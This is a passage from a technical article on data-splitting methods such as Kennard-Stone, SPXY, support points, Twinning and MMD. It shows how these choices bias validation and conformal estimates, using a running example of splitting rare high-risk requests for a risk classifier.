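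Zheng and colleagues were choosing samples for transferring a model between two instruments, and they picked weights that gave low errors on their validation and prediction sets. Picking weights this way would be a problem when splitting data, because each weight produces a different validation set. A weight could give the lowest validation error only because it leaves the easiest cases for validation.

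### Class labels, severity levels and several kinds of risk

SPXY assumes that the size of the difference between two targets is meaningful. A risk score of 0.9 is farther from 0.1 than from 0.8, but labels such as "malicious code", "toxic chemicals" and "pathogens" have no such order. If a team arbitrarily numbered them 1, 2 and 3, the target distance from code to pathogens would be twice the distance from code to chemicals. DataSplits therefore advises against SPXY for classification and recommends stratified splits.

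With only two classes the distance makes sense, but it doesn't determine how many cases of each class go to each side of the split. In *Establishment of online deep learning model for insect-affected pests in “Yali” pears*, SPXY split 960 pears 80/20. The validation set received 68 of the 368 insect-affected pears, or 18.5%, and 20.9% of the healthy ones. This difference matters little with hundreds of pears in each class, but with ten high-risk cases a similar skew could leave one or none in validation.

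One way to control the numbers is to select within each class separately. Tan and Grellois (2026) did this on 15 classification datasets in *Enhancing Automated Machine Learning via Homogeneous Train-Test Splitting Methods*. Their "SPXY" runs farthest-first selection inside each class, so it doesn't use the joint distance. *Dual-sPLS* (2023) presents a related method, CalValXy, where the user decides how many training cases to take from each subset of the data and a distance rule chooses them. If the subsets are risk bands, a team could use this method to reserve two high-risk cases for validation. But the rule would still take the most unusual high-risk cases for training and leave the more typical ones for validation.

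Severity levels have an order, so a team can turn them into numbers, but the team has to judge how far apart to space them. With levels coded 0, 1, 2 and 3, each step adds a third to the joint distance. If the team codes the highest level as 10 because it is much worse than the others, the step from 0 to 1 adds a tenth and the step from 2 to 10 adds eight tenths.

Hernanda, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Multispectral Fluorescence Imaging for Fast Identification of Cold Stress in Pepper Plants*, used SPXY with no, moderate and severe cold stress coded as 0, 1 and 2. They wanted 70% of the data for training, but SPXY selected nearly 75% of the 744 measurements from unstressed plants. They attributed this to running SPXY on the whole pool instead of within each class. SPXY can therefore overselect a class other than the severe one, depending on how widely the inputs in each class are spread.

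A request may also have several risk scores, for example one for cyber attacks and one for biological harm. Galvão and colleagues handled each diesel property separately, which is possible when each property has its own model. But a single validation set for all the risks needs a single target distance. *Optimal data division for empowering artificial neural network models* (Apinantanakon, Sunat and Kinmond, 2019) gives a formula for the Euclidean distance over all the targets.

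Comparing the scores for each risk separately keeps information that an overall score would lose. Suppose one request scores 0.9 for cyber risk and 0 for biological risk, and another has these scores reversed. The highest score for each request is 0.9, so a target distance based on the highest score is zero, while the Euclidean distance between the two pairs of scores is about 1.27. The team has to put the scores on comparable scales first, or the one with the largest numbers will dominate the distance.

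DataSplits accepts only one target per case, while Eigenvector Research's *Spxy* accepts several. According to its documentation, *Spxy* also calculates distance differently from the method in the 2005 paper. Two teams that report an "SPXY split" of the same data may therefore have different validation sets.

### Variants of the distance

Most later variants keep the selection rule but change what goes into the distance. One of them, MDKS, replaces the Euclidean distance between inputs with the Mahalanobis distance. Apinantanakon and colleagues describe MDKS, published in 2012, as Kennard-Stone with the Mahalanobis distance and no target term, but in DataSplits the same name refers to a version with a target term. Apinantanakon and colleagues call their own combination of Mahalanobis distance and target term M-SPXY. They found that it led to more accurate classifiers than MDKS on test sets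 they had drawn at random beforehand.

*SPXYE* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2019) adds a third term to the distance, the difference between two examples in a preliminary model's error. Suppose a first classifier gives most requests roughly the right score but rates a dangerous one as harmless. That request has an unusual error, so SPXYE is more likely to select it for training. This may help the final classifier learn from the mistake, but it also removes a hard case from validation. Gao and colleagues compared the resulting models on a separate test set of molecules and concluded only that SPXYE might serve as an alternative to the existing methods.

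HSPXY combines the Euclidean distance between inputs with a cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between them. If a team describes requests by word counts, requests with counts of (2, 1) and (20, 10) are about 20 apart in Euclidean distance, but their cosine distance is zero because the proportions are identical. Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *HSPXY*, argue that methods that ignore this kind of correlation may put cases in the wrong set. Their models had lower errors than those built with random, Kennard-Stone or SPXY splits, but the tests used small chemical databases.

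None of these changes deals with the main difficulty for rare high-risk cases, because training still gets every pick and validation gets the leftovers.

### Does splitting on targets bias the result?

A validation result should show how a model will do on cases whose targets are still unknown. SPXY chooses the validation cases partly by their targets, which can make them easier or harder than the cases the model will meet in use. Chemists sometimes want part of this effect. *Quantitative Analysis Model for the Powder Content of Zanthoxylum bungeanum* describes using SPXY to ensure that every target in the held-back set falls within the range of the training targets. The model then doesn't have to extrapolate beyond that range, so the held-back set doesn't test how well it can.

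*A prediction model of rubber content in the dried root* reports using SPXY to divide 125 root samples by their rubber content. The highest value was 28.70% in the training set but only 20.77% in the validation set, so the validation error gives no direct evidence about the richest roots. If the target were a risk score, the validation set would lack the most dangerous cases. The bias can also affect the average over ordinary cases. In simulations, Xu and Goodacre found that SPXY validation sets generally gave poor estimates of performance.

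Stratified splits also use targets, and a defender of SPXY could point out that few people object to them. But a stratified split uses the target only to assign each case to a band, then selects cases at random within each band. Each of the ten high-risk requests therefore has the same 20% chance of being in validation, and over many draws no kind of high-risk request is favoured.

Requests don't need equal chances of being held back, as long as the team knows the chances. The team could hold back five of the ten high-risk requests and 198 of the other 990. When estimating the overall error rate, it would then count each high-risk request twice and each of the others five times to restore the original proportions.

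Under SPXY, a case's chance of being in validation is either zero or one. C and E have no chance, and no weighting of B and D can show how the model would have handled C and E. The objection therefore applies more to the loss of random selection than to the use of targets, and it applies to Kennard-Stone as well. Extra assumptions sometimes make a correction possible. For example, Fekhari, Iooss and colleagues (2022), in *Model predictivity assessment*, reweight the errors on deliberately chosen test cases using a statistical model of how errors vary across the inputs.

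A simpler protection is to draw a test set at random before running SPXY. Galvão and colleagues did this with their diesel samples, and criticized an earlier study for taking its test cases from a validation set that a splitting method had produced. *Key Indicator Detection and Authenticity Identification of Beer Based on Near-Infrared Spectroscopy* did the same, setting aside 84 random samples before using SPXY to divide the rest 2:1 into training and validation sets. For the 1,000 requests, the team would need to stratify the random draw to ensure that the test set contains high-risk requests.

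SPXY is deterministic, so it gives the same split each time. *Quantitative Analysis of Polyphenols in Lonicera caerulea Based on Mid-Infrared Spectroscopy* reports excellent reproducibility for SPXY because its performance score had a standard deviation of 0.000, but that is no evidence that the score would hold up on other samples.

### Noisy risk labels

Reviewers often disagree about how dangerous a request is, and these disagreements can change a split based on a joint distance. Suppose a reviewer gives D a risk score of 0.2 instead of 0. D is still far below the high-risk threshold of 0.5, but its distance from F rises from 0.4 to 0.6. SPXY now picks D instead of C for the last training place, so C, a high-risk case, goes to validation.

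A larger mistake can also make an ordinary case one of the first picks. If a reviewer wrongly gives B a score of 1.0, B and F become the most distant pair, with a distance of 1.9. SPXY starts with that pair, so the wrong label is certain to be in the training set. Neither error would affect Kennard-Stone. The change to D would not affect a stratified split, because D stays in the same risk band, but the split would count B as high-risk.

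## Matching the distribution of the whole pool

Kennard-Stone and SPXY select training cases that are spread out and leave the rest for validation, so neither set has the same distribution as the pool. Other methods are designed to represent both inputs and targets proportionally, which requires a measure of how different two distributions are.

### The energy distance

Székely and Rizzo, two statisticians, proposed the energy distance in 2004 to test whether samples come from a given distribution. For two distributions F and G, it is

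D(F, G) = 2 E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖

Here X and X′ are independent draws from F, Y and Y′ are independent draws from G, ‖·‖ is the Euclidean distance and E is the average over draws. D is zero when F and G are identical and positive otherwise (Mak and Joseph, 2016, *Support Points*).

To compare a validation set of n cases v with a pool of N cases z, the developer averages over the actual cases:

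D = (2/nN) Σᵢ Σⱼ ‖vᵢ − zⱼ‖ − (1/n²) Σᵢ Σₖ ‖vᵢ − vₖ‖ − (1/N²) Σⱼ Σₗ ‖zⱼ − zₗ‖

- The distances between validation cases and pool cases count twice with a plus sign. They are small when the validation cases lie where the pool is crowded.
- The distances within the validation set have a minus sign, which rewards spread. Without this term, the best validation set would be a cluster near the middle of the pool.
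- The distances within the pool are the same for every validation set, so they don't affect the choice. They bring D down to zero when the match is perfect.

In the six-case example, each case has an input x and a risk score y. Dividing x and y by their standard deviations (3.5 and about 0.45) puts them on comparable scales. For the validation set B and E, the three terms give 3.464 − 1.406 − 1.716, or about 0.34. This is the lowest value among the 15 possible pairs, some of which appear below.

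| Validation set | High-risk cases in it | Energy distance |
|---|---|---|
| B, E | E | 0.34 |
| C, D | C | 0.39 |
| A, E | E | 0.39 |
| A, F | none | 0.49 |
| D, E | E | 0.55 |
| C, F | C | 0.57 |
| C, E | C and E | 1.38 |

The three sets with the lowest energy distance each contain exactly one high-risk case. The fourth, A and F, contains none, but it has a lower energy distance than the other five sets with one. Its inputs match the pool's well enough to make up for the missing high scores.

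### Support points and SPlit

Mak and Joseph define the support points of a distribution as the n points that minimize the energy distance to it. The points are denser where the distribution is denser, but they are still spaced apart from one another. As n grows, their distribution converges to the original. Cluster centres from k-means don't necessarily have this property, so a validation set built from them can misrepresent the pool no matter how large the set is.

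Support points can lie anywhere in the space, including where the pool has no case. Joseph and Vakayil (2021), in *SPlit*, turned them into a splitting method:

1. Standardize every column, including the target, to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.
2. Compute as many support points as the smaller of the two sets needs. For an 800/200 split, this means 200 points for validation.
3. Take the first support point, find the nearest case in the pool and move that case to the validation set.
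4. Repeat step 3 for each further support point, using only cases that are still in the pool. The cases left at the end form the training set.

Removing each case as soon as it is chosen prevents two support points from being matched to the same case. The computation in step 2 starts from random positions and may stop at a solution that is good but not the best, so two runs can give different splits. A team that uses SPlit should therefore publish the list of validation cases as well as the method's name. In Joseph and Vakayil's test, SPlit took an average of 1.6 seconds to split 1,030 concrete samples, each described by nine numbers.

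A team that also wants a separate test set can choose the test points first, then compute the validation points with the test points held fixed. The term that rewards spread keeps the two sets apart.

Joseph and Vakayil convert an unordered label with m possible values into m − 1 numerical columns. This avoids the arbitrary numbering that makes SPXY unsuitable for such labels.

### Data Twinning

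Large pools make SPlit slow, because each round of the computation compares every support point with every case. Vakayil and Joseph (2021), in *Data Twinning*, proposed a faster method. They first proved that matching the validation set to the pool is the same problem as matching it to the training set. If γ is the share of cases held back, then

D(validation, pool) = (1 − γ)² × D(validation, training)

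The energy distance accounts for how close the two sets are to each other. According to Vakayil and Joseph, the earlier methods (Kennard-Stone, SPXY and Duplex) reward spread within a set but not closeness between the two sets.

Finding the best split is NP-hard, so Twinning uses a shortcut. For an 80/20 split, it puts a starting case in validation and its four nearest neighbours in training. It then moves from the farthest of those four to the nearest unused case, puts that case in validation, and puts its four nearest unused neighbours in training. It repeats this step until no cases remain.

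In a small pool, the starting case can greatly change the split. To hold back two of the six cases, Twinning works in groups of three. In their speed tests, Vakayil and Joseph started with the case farthest from the centre of the pool, which here is F. F goes to validation, while D and E go to training. The nearest unused case to E is C, so C joins F in validation. If Twinning starts with A instead, B and D go to training, and F joins A in validation. This validation set has no high-risk case, but its energy distance is lower than that of C and F (0.49 against 0.57).

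Vakayil and Joseph used Twinning to split about two million New York taxi trips on a laptop in about two minutes, and estimated that SPlit would have taken a month. SPlit produced better matches when the pool, the number of columns and the share held back were all small. R Documentation's *SPlit* also states that Twinning's results may be worse on small datasets. Twinning's speed is not a reason to prefer it for 1,000 requests with a few columns each.

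Twinning puts the nearest neighbours of each validation case in training by design. As with Kennard-Stone, near-copies of a request will end up on both sides of the split unless the team groups them first.

### Maximum mean discrepancy and kernel herding

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares distributions by similarity instead of distance. It uses a kernel, a function k that gives a higher value to a more similar pair of cases:

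MMD² = E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2 E k(X, Y)

The terms cancel if draws from the two distributions are as similar to each other as draws from the same distribution. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 for identical cases and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The user must choose σ, which sets how quickly the kernel falls. In *PTED*, a paper on software for comparing samples, Stone (2026) notes that developers often set σ to the median distance between cases, and that this is a convention rather than the best choice. Using the negative distance −‖x − y‖ as the kernel gives the energy distance, a special case of MMD² with no σ to choose.

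Kernel herding, which Chen, Welling and Smola introduced in 2010, builds a low-MMD subset one case at a time. After t picks s₁ to sₜ, the next pick is the case x that maximizes

(1/N) Σⱼ k(x, zⱼ) − (1/(t + 1)) Σᵢ k(x, sᵢ)

The first sum is large for a case that resembles many others in the pool, and the second lowers the score of a case that resembles earlier picks. Kernel herding therefore starts with the most typical case, whereas Kennard-Stone starts with the two cases farthest from each other. Both methods produce nested selections.

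Suppose 99% of the requests in a pool are of one kind and 1% are of another, with a similarity of 1 within a kind and 0 between kinds. After t picks of the common kind, another common request scores 0.99 − t/(t + 1), while a rare one scores 0.01. The two scores are equal at the fiftieth pick, and at the next pick the rare request scores higher and is chosen. A validation set of 40 would contain no rare requests, and a set of 200 would contain two.

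### Improving a stratified split by swapping

Tan and Grellois use MMD to improve a split that already has the right class proportions. Their method starts with a stratified split, then tries exchanging a training case for a test case of the same class. It accepts a swap only if the swap lowers

L = MMD + 2 Σ꜀ |p_train(c) − p_test(c)|

where p_train(c) and p_test(c) are the shares of class c in the two sets. The method tries 20 swaps per round and stops after 50 rounds, or earlier if no swap helps. To save time, it estimates the MMD from five random subsamples of up to 500 cases per side. On 15 public datasets, this gave a higher average similarity between the two sets than the five established methods they tested.

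Swapping two cases of the same class leaves the class shares unchanged, so the penalty in the formula should stay constant. The stratified start, rather than the penalty, protects the number of high-risk cases if the classes are risk bands. If a team stratified the 1,000 requests by topic instead, a swap could move a high-risk request out of validation, and L would still fall if the overall match improved.

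### How much accuracy does matching add?

With random sampling, the typical gap between the measured error and the true error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of validation cases, so halving the gap takes four times as many cases. Vakayil and Joseph write that support points can shrink the gap at almost the rate 1/n, so halving it would take only about twice as many. They cite Mak and Joseph for this rate, but Mak and Joseph's theorem is much weaker than that claim.

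Mak and Joseph proved that, for a suitable loss function,

|measured error − true error| ≤ C √D

where C depends on the loss function but not on the validation cases. They then showed how quickly D falls when the cases are exact support points. The resulting bound on the gap is better than 1/√n only by a factor of about (log n)^(1/(2p)), where p is the number of columns including the target. For 200 validation cases, this factor is about 1.5 with two columns. With the 4,096 numbers per prompt that Khatri and colleagues used, plus a target, it is about 1.0002. Constants in the bound can also change with p, so these figures only show how weak the guarantee becomes.

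The theorem also has conditions that an AI evaluation may not meet:

- The distribution must be continuous and either bounded or without very heavy tails.
- The loss must be smooth, and the required smoothness grows with the number of columns. A missed-attack rate doesn't qualify, because a classifier's error on a request jumps from 0 to 1 when the score crosses the threshold.
- The validation cases must be the support points themselves. SPlit replaces them with the nearest real cases and may not have found the exact minimum to begin with.

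Mak and Joseph suspect that the true rate is better than the one they proved. In their simulations, support points had clearly smaller errors than random samples in up to 500 dimensions. Joseph and Vakayil acknowledge that the proven gain is only a logarithmic factor and rely on the faster rates seen in practice. Support points may therefore work well for estimating an average error, but a team can't cite the 1/n rate as a guarantee.

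### Why a good match can miss the tail

With a single column, such as the risk score, the energy distance has a simpler form:

D = 2 ∫ (F(t) − G(t))² dt

F(t) is the share of the pool with a score of t or less, and G(t) is the same share for the validation set. Suppose the validation set perfectly matches the lowest 99% of the scores and contains nothing from the top 1%. Below the tail threshold, G is F/0.99, which exceeds F by at most 0.01. Above the threshold, G is 1 and F is at least 0.99. The difference never exceeds 0.01, so its square never exceeds 0.0001. Dropping the tail therefore adds at most 0.0002 times the width of the risk scale.

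An energy distance has no natural scale, as Stone points out, so 0.0002 needs something to compare it with. *Attention Kernels for Learning Maps Between Heavy-Tailed Measures* (2026) uses the distance between two random samples from the same distribution, which is positive on average because of chance. For a random validation set, the average energy distance to the pool is

(N − n)/(N − 1) × (average distance between two cases in the pool) / n

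Suppose 990 of the 1,000 requests have scores spread evenly from 0 to 0.5, and the ten high-risk requests have scores spread evenly from 0.5 to 1. For a random validation set of 200, the formula gives an energy distance of about 0.0007. For a set of 200 evenly spread low-risk requests and no high-risk ones, the distance is about 0.00007. By this measure, the second set is ten times better than a typical random one, even though it can't reveal any missed attacks.

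Stone recommends a permutation test, which shuffles the cases between the two sets many times and checks how often the shuffled sets differ at least as much as the real ones. The validation set without a tail would pass easily, because most shuffles would differ more. Stone writes that many ordinary points can similarly hide a few extreme ones in a related test of whether one sample lies within the range of another.

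Adding more columns doesn't solve the problem. If the tail makes up a share ε of the pool and the validation set matches everything else perfectly, then in any number of dimensions

D(validation, pool) = ε² × D(tail, rest)

For a 1% tail, the difference between high-risk and ordinary requests is multiplied by 0.0001. The energy distance would reach the average for a random set of 200 only if the high-risk requests were, on average, at least 20 times as far from the ordinary ones as two requests in the pool are from each other. The same formula holds for MMD², which can't exceed 2 with a Gaussian kernel, so dropping the tail adds at most 0.0002 however extreme the high-risk requests are.

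The best possible match can still include the tail. With one column, the support points sit at evenly spaced percentiles. For 200 points, the top two are at 99.25% and 99.75%, so both fall in the top 1%. With fewer than 50 points, none do. SPlit can come close to the best possible match when there are few columns. In the insurance simulation by Guo and colleagues, which had one input, it kept the number of extreme losses much steadier than random splitting did.

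The risk score has much less influence when it is one column among thousands. Suppose a team marks the ten high-risk requests with a 1 and the rest with a 0. After standardization, the two labels are about 10 units apart, which is a large gap for one column. But with 4,096 other standardized columns, two requests are typically about 90 units apart, and a difference in label raises that only to about 91. A low energy distance then reflects almost entirely how similar the inputs are.

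### Matching within risk bands

The team can prevent this by first setting the number of validation cases in each risk band, then matching distributions only within each band. For the 1,000 requests, it would run SPlit once on the ten high-risk requests to choose two, and once on the other 990 to choose 198. The validation set can't end up without high-risk requests, because the overall match no longer determines how many it contains.

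In *Sample selection from a given dataset to validate machine learning models*, Iooss (2021) used this approach on data from French nuclear reactors, computing support points separately for shutdowns with high and low iodine activity. The 90 observations were divided almost equally between the two classes, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works for a rare class.

Joseph and Vakayil argue against selecting within each class separately. They drew 20 test cases from a pool of 100 points in three classes, two of which should have received about four test cases each. When they ignored the classes, those two received two and three. Selecting within each class gave the right numbers, but some test points from different classes almost overlapped, so the test set covered the inputs less evenly. They preferred to add the class labels as extra columns and match all the columns at once,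 which balanced the classes well in their example.

That preference makes sense when every class has about 20 cases or more. With only ten high-risk cases, a validation set that gets one or two fewer of them could end up with none, so it is better to guarantee their number and accept a few overlapping points. The overlap may even be useful, because harmless and dangerous requests that look alike test whether the classifier can tell them apart.

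Matching within the band also makes the choice of held-back high-risk requests depend less on chance. Six of the ten requests concern malicious code, three toxic chemicals and one a pathogen. If requests of the same kind are at distance 0 and requests of different kinds at distance 1, the energy distance within the band is the sum of the squared differences between each kind's share of the held-back requests and its share of all ten. It is 0.06 for one code and one chemical request, and 0.26 for either two code requests or one code request and the pathogen request. A stratified random split picks two code requests a third of the time, but the matching method always picks one code and one chemical request.

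When the team holds back two of the ten requests, the pathogen request always goes to training, because it is only a tenth of the pool and would take up half of the validation set. If the team holds back five, the best match has three code requests and two others. Those two can be both chemical requests, or one chemical request and the pathogen request, and the two options tie at 0.02. To ensure that the classifier is tested on the pathogen request in validation, the team has to put it there deliberately.

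## What a non-random split does to the measured performance

Deliberately putting the pathogen request in validation tests the classifier on it but also changes what the validation score means. The same is true of any rule that picks cases by their inputs or targets.

### Why the leftover cases are usually easier

Kennard-Stone always picks the farthest remaining case, so every validation case is at least as close to a training case as the last pick was. In the six-case example, the last pick, C, was three units from its nearest training case, and the validation cases B and E are each one unit from theirs. Most models make smaller errors near cases they were trained on, so the validation score tends to be too good.

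The validation set also leaves out cases at the edges of the pool. When the input is a single number, as in the example, the cases with the smallest and largest inputs (A and F) always go to training. If a seventh case came from the same source, there would be a 2 in 7 chance that its input was the smallest or largest of the seven. The model would then have to extrapolate, which no validation case tests. SPXY also tends to leave extreme targets out of validation.

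A nearby case is easier to predict only if similar inputs tend to have similar targets. D and E don't fit this pattern, and neither do dangerous requests worded like harmless ones. Kennard-Stone may therefore inflate a risk classifier's score less than it inflates the scores of chemical models, the source of most evidence on this bias.

### How large the bias is

In the simulations described earlier, Xu and Goodacre used Kennard-Stone and SPXY to put between 10% and 80% of the cases in training. The gap between validation accuracy and accuracy on 1,000 new cases was wider with these two methods than with cross-validation or repeated random splits. Validation accuracy was generally too low when 10–20% of the cases were in training and too high when more than 50% were.

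SPXY gave more optimistic estimates than Kennard-Stone. On an easy dataset of 30 cases, a support vector machine (a standard classifier) reached 100% validation accuracy when SPXY put only 30% of the cases in training. Kennard-Stone needed at least 70% for the same score. Across all the splitting methods Xu and Goodacre used, the support vector machines they tuned on that dataset classified 83% to 91% of new cases correctly.

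Retraining also helps explain the low scores at 10–20%. Before testing on new cases, Xu and Goodacre retrained each model on the training and validation cases together. A model trained on three cases will usually do worse than one trained on all 30, whichever three they are. Retraining can't explain the high scores above 50%, though, since the extra cases should have helped the final model.

Martin, Harten and colleagues (2012), in *Does rational selection of training and test sets improve the outcome*, tested whether non-random splits produce better models or just easier validation sets. They trained models to predict the toxicity of chemicals from their structure. For each kind of toxicity, they set aside a random 20% of the chemicals for a final test. They split the rest 80/20 into training and validation sets, either at random or with one of three distance-based methods, including Kennard-Stone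 and sphere exclusion. The distance-based splits gave better validation scores, but the resulting models did about as well on the final test as those from random splits. The better validation scores therefore came mainly from easier validation cases.

In a larger experiment that shows how big the difference can be, Crucitti and Mosquera Orgueira (2026, *Train–test splits matter more for evaluation than for performance*) compared 15 splitting methods on 15 drug-discovery datasets from Merck. Each dataset included compounds that Merck had tested later than the others. The researchers split the earlier compounds 80/20, trained a model on the larger part, and compared its validation score with its score on the later compounds. They scored the models mainly by Spearman correlation, which is 1 when a model ranks the compounds in exactly the right order.

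With SPXY, the validation score was typically about 0.22 higher than the score on the later compounds. When the researchers instead used k-means to form ten clusters and kept each cluster whole on one side of the split, the gap was about 0.02. SPXY produced slightly better models, but they scored only about 0.02 higher on the later compounds than those from the k-means split, a tenth of the difference between the two gaps.

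Some of the 0.22 arises because the later compounds differed from the earlier ones, a change that a random split would also miss. Whole-cluster splits may have come close to the right answer because the clusters they held back happened to be about as unfamiliar as the later compounds. But both methods were tested against the same later compounds, so the change over time doesn't explain the difference of 0.20 between them.

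Crucitti and Mosquera Orgueira also checked the explanation directly and found that the validation sets from Kennard-Stone and its relatives were much closer to the training sets than the later compounds were. The bias hardly changed when they replaced their fixed model with the best of five tuned model types, which suggests that the bias comes from the choice of cases rather than from one kind of model. When they cut every pool to 150 compounds, Kennard-Stone and its relatives still overstated the correlation by 0.16 to 0.27.

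Repeated measurements can make the bias worse. *The Relevance of Goodness‐of‐fit, Robustness and Prediction Validation Categories of OECD‐QSAR Principles*, another study of chemical models, used a Kennard-Stone-like split on data with pairs of repeated measurements. The algorithm put one measurement from each pair in the training set and the other in the validation set, and on some datasets the validation scores resembled the misleadingly good training scores.

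Some researchers treat a Kennard-Stone split as a stricter test than a random one, as *Machine Learning Prediction of Thermal Properties of PHB/PHBV-Based Materials* (2026) does in its study of biodegradable plastics. Under Kennard-Stone, its scores stayed about the same for melting and glass transition temperatures and fell moderately for crystallization temperature. The fall shows that Kennard-Stone doesn't always inflate scores, but the two stable scores are weak evidence against inflation, because a Kennard-Stone validation set can be easy too.

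### Similarity between the two sets

Tan and Grellois, in a version of their paper from before peer review, measured how closely the two sides of a split resembled each other on 15 public classification datasets. They calculated the MMD between the sides and ran a permutation test with 50 shuffles. If z is the number of standard deviations by which the real MMD exceeds the shuffled average, their similarity score is

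similarity = 100% × exp(−max(z, 0))

| Splitting method | Average MMD similarity |
|---|---|
| Random | 78.9% |
| Stratified | 80.2% |
| Kennard-Stone | 6.9% |
| SPXY (within classes) | 9.7% |
| Duplex (within classes) | 30.0% |

If z follows a normal distribution, as it roughly should for a random split, the formula gives an average of 76%. The 78.9% for random splits is close to that, so it doesn't mean that they fell a fifth short of a good match. A random split would also miss the study's 90% target nearly half the time. Chance doesn't explain the low scores of the distance-based methods. Kennard-Stone scored 100% on one dataset, so its average on the other 14 was below 0.5%, far below the 76% expected from a random split.

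The version of SPXY that Tan and Grellois used leaves out the joint distance, so the 9.7% doesn't apply to the 2005 method.

They also compared model scores using weighted F1, which combines the share of a model's positive calls that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. On a dataset of brain recordings, Kennard-Stone scored 0.701 and a random split scored 0.965. On heart failure records, Kennard-Stone scored higher, at 0.887 against 0.760. But each method had its own test set, and there was no independent set for comparing the models. The heart failure result could mean that Kennard-Stone trained a better model, left easier patients for testing, or both. The experiment also used a single random seed, so chance may account for some of the difference.

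### A biased score can still pick a good model

A team can still pick the better of two classifiers using a validation set that overstates the performance of both by the same amount. Xu and Goodacre found that the model settings chosen with Kennard-Stone and SPXY were mostly reasonable, and did about as well on new cases as those chosen with other splits. The exceptions occurred when the validation set was so easy that several settings scored 100%. Their program broke such ties in favour of the simplest model, which was sometimes too simple.

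Crucitti and Mosquera Orgueira ran a similar comparison with five types of model. SPXY ranked near the top for choosing the model that did best on the later compounds, and k-means whole-cluster splitting ranked last, but the differences were small and not statistically significant. With pools of only 150 compounds, no splitting method reliably identified the best model. The researchers suggest that a team could choose its model with a Kennard-Stone type of split, then split again by whole clusters and retrain to estimate performance.

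Ties are a particular danger when SPXY puts all ten high-risk requests in the training set, because even a classifier that marks every request as low-risk can then score 100% on the validation set.

### Confidence intervals and conformal guarantees

Teams usually report an error rate with a confidence interval. The standard formulas estimate how much the rate would vary if the team drew the validation cases again at random. A deterministic split has no random draw to repeat, and the interval doesn't account for bias in how the team chose the cases.

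Suppose 200 of the 1,000 requests are unusual and lie far from all the others. With 800 training places, Kennard-Stone puts all 200 in training, so the 200 validation requests are all ordinary. The classifier gets 2% of future ordinary requests wrong and 30% of unusual ones. If 20% of future requests are unusual, its true error rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 30% = 7.6%. On the validation set, it would typically make four errors in 200, or 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.8% to 5.0%. A larger validation set chosen in the same way would narrow the interval, but the estimate would stay near 2%.

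*Conformal prediction* gives a different kind of guarantee. Instead of a single predicted risk score, it gives a range that should contain the true score with a chosen probability, such as 90%. In split conformal prediction, the team fits a model to one group of cases, then measures its errors on n others, which the literature calls calibration cases. If s(x, y) is the size of the error when the input is x and the true score is y, the set of plausible scores for a new request is

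{ y : s(x, y) ≤ q }, where q is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest of the n errors

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up, and α is the accepted rate of failure. With 200 calibration cases and α = 10%, q is the 181st smallest error. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) states the guarantee that the true score falls in the set with probability at least 1 − α if the cases are exchangeable.

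Cases are exchangeable when every ordering of them is equally likely. The new request's error is then equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the ranking, so it falls in the first 181 with probability 181/201, just over 90%. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) explains that this guarantee depends on exchangeable scores and not on a correct model. That makes it attractive for neural networks, but a good model can't restore the guarantee when the split breaks exchangeability.

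*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the simplest sufficient condition, that the cases used for fitting are independent of the calibration cases and the new case. This holds when cases are drawn independently and the team splits them at random. Kennard-Stone violates it because it compares all the cases before choosing which to leave for calibration. A new request isn't selected this way, so it can be more unusual than any calibration case.

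In the example with 200 unusual requests, suppose the model's errors on risk scores are spread evenly from 0 to 0.1 for ordinary requests and from 0 to 0.5 for unusual ones. All 200 calibration cases are ordinary, so q is about 0.09. The range then contains the true score for 90% of future ordinary requests but only 18% of unusual ones, or about 76% overall. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) calls this kind of shortfall the coverage gap, and here it is 14 percentage points. "Coverage" in these papers means the probability that the range contains the true value, not closeness to selected cases. The gap is small when the departure from exchangeability is mild, but a team can rely on this only if it knows how mild the departure is.

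Drawing the calibration cases at random would raise q to about 0.25 and bring the overall figure back to 90%. Even then, the range would contain the true score for every ordinary request but only half of the unusual ones, because the guarantee applies only to the average over all requests. If 1% of requests are high-risk, a 90% guarantee can hold even if the range misses the true score for every high-risk request.

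### Restoring natural proportions by weighting

A team can hold back extra high-risk cases and still estimate the overall error rate if it draws the cases at random with known probabilities. Suppose a pool has 100,000 requests, of which 1,000 (1%) are high-risk. The team draws 500 high-risk and 500 ordinary requests for validation. If the classifier fails on 20% of the high-risk requests and 1% of the ordinary ones, it fails on 100 + 5 = 105 of the 1,000 validation requests, or 10.5%.

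This is almost nine times the failure rate in ordinary use. Each high-risk request had a 500/1,000 chance of selection, so it stands for two requests in the pool. Each ordinary one had a 500/99,000 chance, so it stands for 198. In general, if πᵢ is the probability of selecting case i, ℓᵢ is its loss (here 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise) and N is the size of the pool, then

estimated failure rate = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ / πᵢ

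This gives (100 × 2 + 5 × 198) / 100,000 = 1.19%, the same as 0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 1%.

The corrected overall failure rate is less precise than one from a purely random set of 1,000, with a standard error of about 0.44 percentage points compared with 0.34. Only five ordinary failures account for 990 of the 1,190 estimated failures, so one more or fewer would change the result noticeably. The failure rate on high-risk requests, however, is much more precise. A random set would contain about ten such requests, giving a standard error of about 13 points. With 500 high-risk requests, it is about 1.8 points.

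*On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) describes the same correction for algorithms that choose which cases people should label. The correction removes the bias exactly if the algorithm chooses cases at random and records the probabilities it used. The proof in *UPAL* (2011) also requires every case in the pool to have a nonzero chance of being chosen, a condition that Kennard-Stone and SPXY do not meet.

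A team that wants to select by distance could turn the distances into selection probabilities. In the pool with 200 unusual requests and 800 ordinary ones, it could give each unusual request a 50% chance of going into validation and each ordinary one a 12.5% chance. The validation set would then contain about 100 of each, with weights of 2 and 8 respectively. This makes the split somewhat less predictable, but the team can still estimate the overall error rate without bias.

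*Active testing* goes further by choosing cases one at a time, with higher probabilities where it expects the model to make large errors. *Active Testing* (2021) corrects for this with an estimator from Farquhar and colleagues. If the plan is to select M of N cases, and the algorithm chose the m-th one with probability qₘ, that case's loss gets the weight

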